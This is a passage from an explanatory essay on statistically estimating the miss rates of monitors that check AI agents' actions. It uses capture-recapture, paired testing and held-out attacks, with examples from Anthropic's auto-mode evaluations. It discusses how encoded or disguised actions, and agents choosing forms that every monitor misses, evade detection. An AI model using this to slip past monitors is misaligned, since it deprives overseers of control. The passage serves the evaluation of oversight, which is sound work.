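| 5% | 6.3% |
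| 1% | 6.0% |
| 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 0.0001% | 0.7% |

Belin attributes the failure to the assumption that fields are independent, which does not hold for relatives at the same address.

*A Method for Calibrating False-Match Rates in Record Linkage* (Belin and Rubin, 1995) instead estimates the false-match rate from the distribution of match weights. On a graph of these weights, true links form one hump and false links another. Clerks' decisions on an old file are used to estimate the shape of each hump. In the data Belin used to try an early form of the method, the shapes were similar in Los Angeles and St Louis, although false links made up 5.9% of links in one city and 9.7% in the other. In a new file, only the combined curve is visible, so the method finds the mixture of two humps that best fits it, then calculates how much of the area above a threshold belongs to false links.

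The early version gave mixed results. With the shapes from Los Angeles, it predicted a false-link rate of 0.95% in St Louis at one threshold, and the observed rate was 0.76%. With the shapes from St Louis, it predicted 2.3% for Los Angeles at a similar threshold, but the observed rate was only 0.35%. In simulations of the later version, Belin and Rubin found that it overstated false-match rates only slightly on average, even when its assumptions did not hold. Winkler reports that it works reasonably well on lists of people where the humps are well separated, but typically fails on lists of businesses or farms, where they overlap.

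This calibration estimates the rate of false links but not the rate of missed matches. According to *Automatically Estimating Record Linkage False Match Rates* (2007), a Census Bureau paper, estimating both error rates without any labelled pairs is "likely impossible".

Estimating the miss rate this way is even harder for the designer of a monitor. Ten prohibited actions among a million are too few to form a visible hump. With more of them, the method would still have to assume that the misses are the lower end of a hump whose upper end is visible. Disguised actions may instead form a separate hump in the middle of the harmless ones, which the shape of the first hump would not reveal.

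### Comparing what two monitors catch

If two monitors check the same actions, the overlap between their catches can help estimate how many prohibited actions both missed. Biologists call this method capture-recapture. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and then count how many of a second catch have marks. The mathematician George Pólya applied the same reasoning to misprints in the 1970s, and Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example* traces the estimate to a 1949 paper by Chandra Sekar and Deming on counting births and deaths. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, gives Pólya's formula. If one proofreader finds a errors, another finds b, and c of these are the same, then:

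estimated total = a × b ÷ c

Suppose monitor A flags 40 harmful actions and monitor B flags 30, including 24 that A also flags. B therefore catches 60% of A's 40. If B also catches 60% of all harmful actions, its 30 are 60% of the total, so the total is 50. The monitors flagged 46 different actions between them, so both missed about four. The estimated miss rate is 20% for A and 40% for B.

Somebody has to confirm that the flagged actions are harmful and work out which flags refer to the same action. Matching the flags is another record linkage problem, and errors in it distort the estimate. If the two monitors flag different steps of the same attacks and an analyst counts those steps as separate attacks, the overlap might appear to be 20 instead of 24, which would raise the estimated total to 60.

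The more serious problem is that the formula assumes the monitors' misses are independent. Suppose there were another 50 harmful actions in a form that neither monitor can read. They would not change any of the three counts, so the estimated total would still be 50. The true total would be 100, and A's miss rate would be 60% instead of the estimated 20%.

Anthropic's study of 1,053 dangerous commands shows how large the error in a capture-recapture estimate can be, because the true total is known. Auto mode caught 937 of the commands and human testers caught 143, including 137 that auto mode also caught. Capture-recapture therefore estimates the total as 937 × 143 ÷ 137, or about 978. Auto mode and the testers together caught 943, so the estimate implies that both missed 35 commands, when they actually missed 110. Auto mode's miss rate would appear to be 4% instead of 11%.

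Software engineers have found the same bias when estimating how many faults remain in a document after several people have inspected it. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) tested the method on requirements documents with known faults, inspected by professionals at NASA. The estimates tended to be too low, and no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. Some faults are hard for everybody to find, and this alone makes inspectors' misses overlap.

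*Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) describes two usual ways to relax the independence assumption. One is to measure whatever makes some cases harder to catch and estimate each group separately, such as plain and encoded actions. The other is to use more lists and a model that allows some of them to depend on one another. With a third monitor, C, a designer can test whether A and B are independent on the actions that C caught, but nobody can test this on the actions that all three missed. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) points out that models which fit the observed data equally well can therefore give arbitrarily different totals. It advises against publishing an estimate without a suitable assumption about the unseen cases.

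The method works better with sources that fail for different reasons. In *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines*, researchers found that two official sources of death records depended heavily on each other, so they merged them and compared the result with church records. A designer could likewise merge the results of two text scanners and compare them with a record of what the agent did to the system. Splitting one source into two is less promising. Statisticians in New Zealand tried dividing the available fields into two sets to link the same lists in two ways, but *Estimating missed links between administrative data lists using dual systems estimation* (2025) reports that both ways tended to miss the same links.

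Linkers have also used capture-recapture to estimate how many matches blocking loses. Winkler applied it to pairs found by four blocking keys in lists of energy companies and obtained a 95% confidence interval of 27 to 160 missed matches. The interval was wide, but it contained the 50 that clerks had found by intensive searching.

Deliberate variation makes the bias worse, because anyone trying to avoid detection has a reason to look for a form that every monitor misses. Capture-recapture then gives, at best, a lower bound on the number of prohibited actions, which can show that a monitor is unacceptable but not that it is safe.

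### How much a small test can show

Testing a monitor on known prohibited actions avoids the need to search for misses, but few real examples are usually available. In auto mode's first evaluation, the monitor missed nine of 52 such actions, or 17%, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. A monitor with a true rate of 9% would miss nine or more out of 52 about 4% of the time, and one with a true rate of 30% would miss nine or fewer about 3% of the time. An estimate based on 100 misses would have a standard error of about 10% of the estimated rate, but at a 17% miss rate that would require about 600 real overeager actions.

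A test with no misses also leaves the miss rate uncertain. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. If all 720 were independent, the true success rate would probably be below 0.4%. If the ten runs of each scenario nearly always ended the same way, there would be only about 72 independent results, and we could only say that the rate was probably below 4%.

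This result also provides little information about the monitor. Even without auto mode, the same attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average, so the agents themselves resisted almost all of them. To measure a monitor's miss rate, testers need cases in which the agent proposes the prohibited action.

### Invented test cases

Because real cases are scarce, companies also test monitors on invented ones. Programmers did something similar decades ago by planting faults in software before testing it. With this method, if testers find 45 of 50 planted faults, they assume they have also found 90% of the real ones. If they have found 90 real faults, they estimate that about ten remain. But Briand and colleagues cite the objection that planted faults are much easier to find than real ones. If those 90 were only 60% of the real faults, 60 would remain.

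Invented prohibited actions can be too easy for the same reason, especially if testers write them in the forms that first come to mind. They can also be harder than real ones if testers disguise them heavily. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, the study behind the AI Security Institute's finding mentioned earlier, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) found that one monitor's measured miss rate ranged from under 1% to 23% depending on how they produced the test cases. A confidence interval doesn't account for this uncertainty, because it reflects only the chance involved in drawing cases of one kind. Ten thousand easy cases would give a very precise estimate, but it would still understate the miss rate on real cases.

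Testers should also follow each invented case through the whole process. The research organisation GovAI examined how companies test monitors that read transcripts after an agent has acted. Its *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* notes that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks but not how often those attacks reach a human reviewer, even though later filters can discard flagged attacks. If a monitor flagged 90% of attacks and a filter then discarded a fifth of those, reviewers would receive only 72% of the attacks.

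### Testing on unseen attacks

Developers who have studied a set of test cases can adjust a monitor to catch those cases without making it better at catching others. A held-out test, which uses cases the developers have never had access to, guards against this.

In its test of auto mode, described earlier, Apollo Research gave Anthropic one set of successful attacks to study and held back another for the retest. The fall in the miss rate from 12% to 7% covers both sets, so it includes attacks that Anthropic had studied. The held-out results are better evidence of a general improvement. If the old version had missed 12% of the held-out attacks, a new version that caught half of those but missed 2% of those the old version caught would have a miss rate of about 8%.

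Anthropic warns against applying the 7% to ordinary use because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The rate in ordinary use is not necessarily lower, though, since an earlier version missed 17% of real overeager actions. The same team produced both sets of attacks, so another team might find weaknesses that neither set covers. Anthropic's announcement does not include the new version's false positive rate, so some of the improvement may come from denying more actions of every kind.

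### Paired testing

Paired testing answers a narrower question, which is whether a monitor gives the same verdict on two forms of one item. Karne's comparison of blunt and indirect requests worked this way. Suppose testers write each of 200 prohibited actions in a second form and run all 400 versions through a monitor, with these invented results:

| | Second form flagged | Second form missed |
|---|---|---|
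| Original flagged | 150 | 30 |
| Original missed | 6 | 14 |

The monitor misses 10% of the originals and 22% of the second forms. If form made no difference, the 36 pairs with different verdicts should split about evenly. They split 30 to 6, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tests.

Paired tests can reveal errors even when nobody knows the correct verdicts. If two forms are equivalent, the monitor must be wrong about one of them whenever its verdicts differ, so 36 disagreements mean at least 36 errors. A company can run these tests on its ordinary logs, but most logged actions are harmless, so this would mainly uncover false alarms. To look for misses, testers can rewrite prohibited actions that the monitor has already caught. In the example, the monitor would miss 30 of the 180 rewritten actions, or 17%. Testers should compare scores as well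 as verdicts, because a drop from 9 to 7 does not change the verdict at a threshold of 6 but leaves less margin for the next change.

A paired test depends on the two forms being equivalent. For commands, testers can check this by running both in identical, isolated copies of a system and comparing the effects, which is more reliable than asking a language model whether they mean the same thing. Testers also have to include harmless pairs, or they may favour a monitor that flags every unfamiliar form.

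The 14 actions that the monitor missed in both forms do not show up as disagreements between verdicts. A paired test alone also cannot provide an overall miss rate, because that depends on how often each form occurs. If a fifth of prohibited actions took the second form, the overall miss rate would be about 12%. An agent that always chose the second form would raise it to 22%, and one that found a form the testers had never tried could raise it further.
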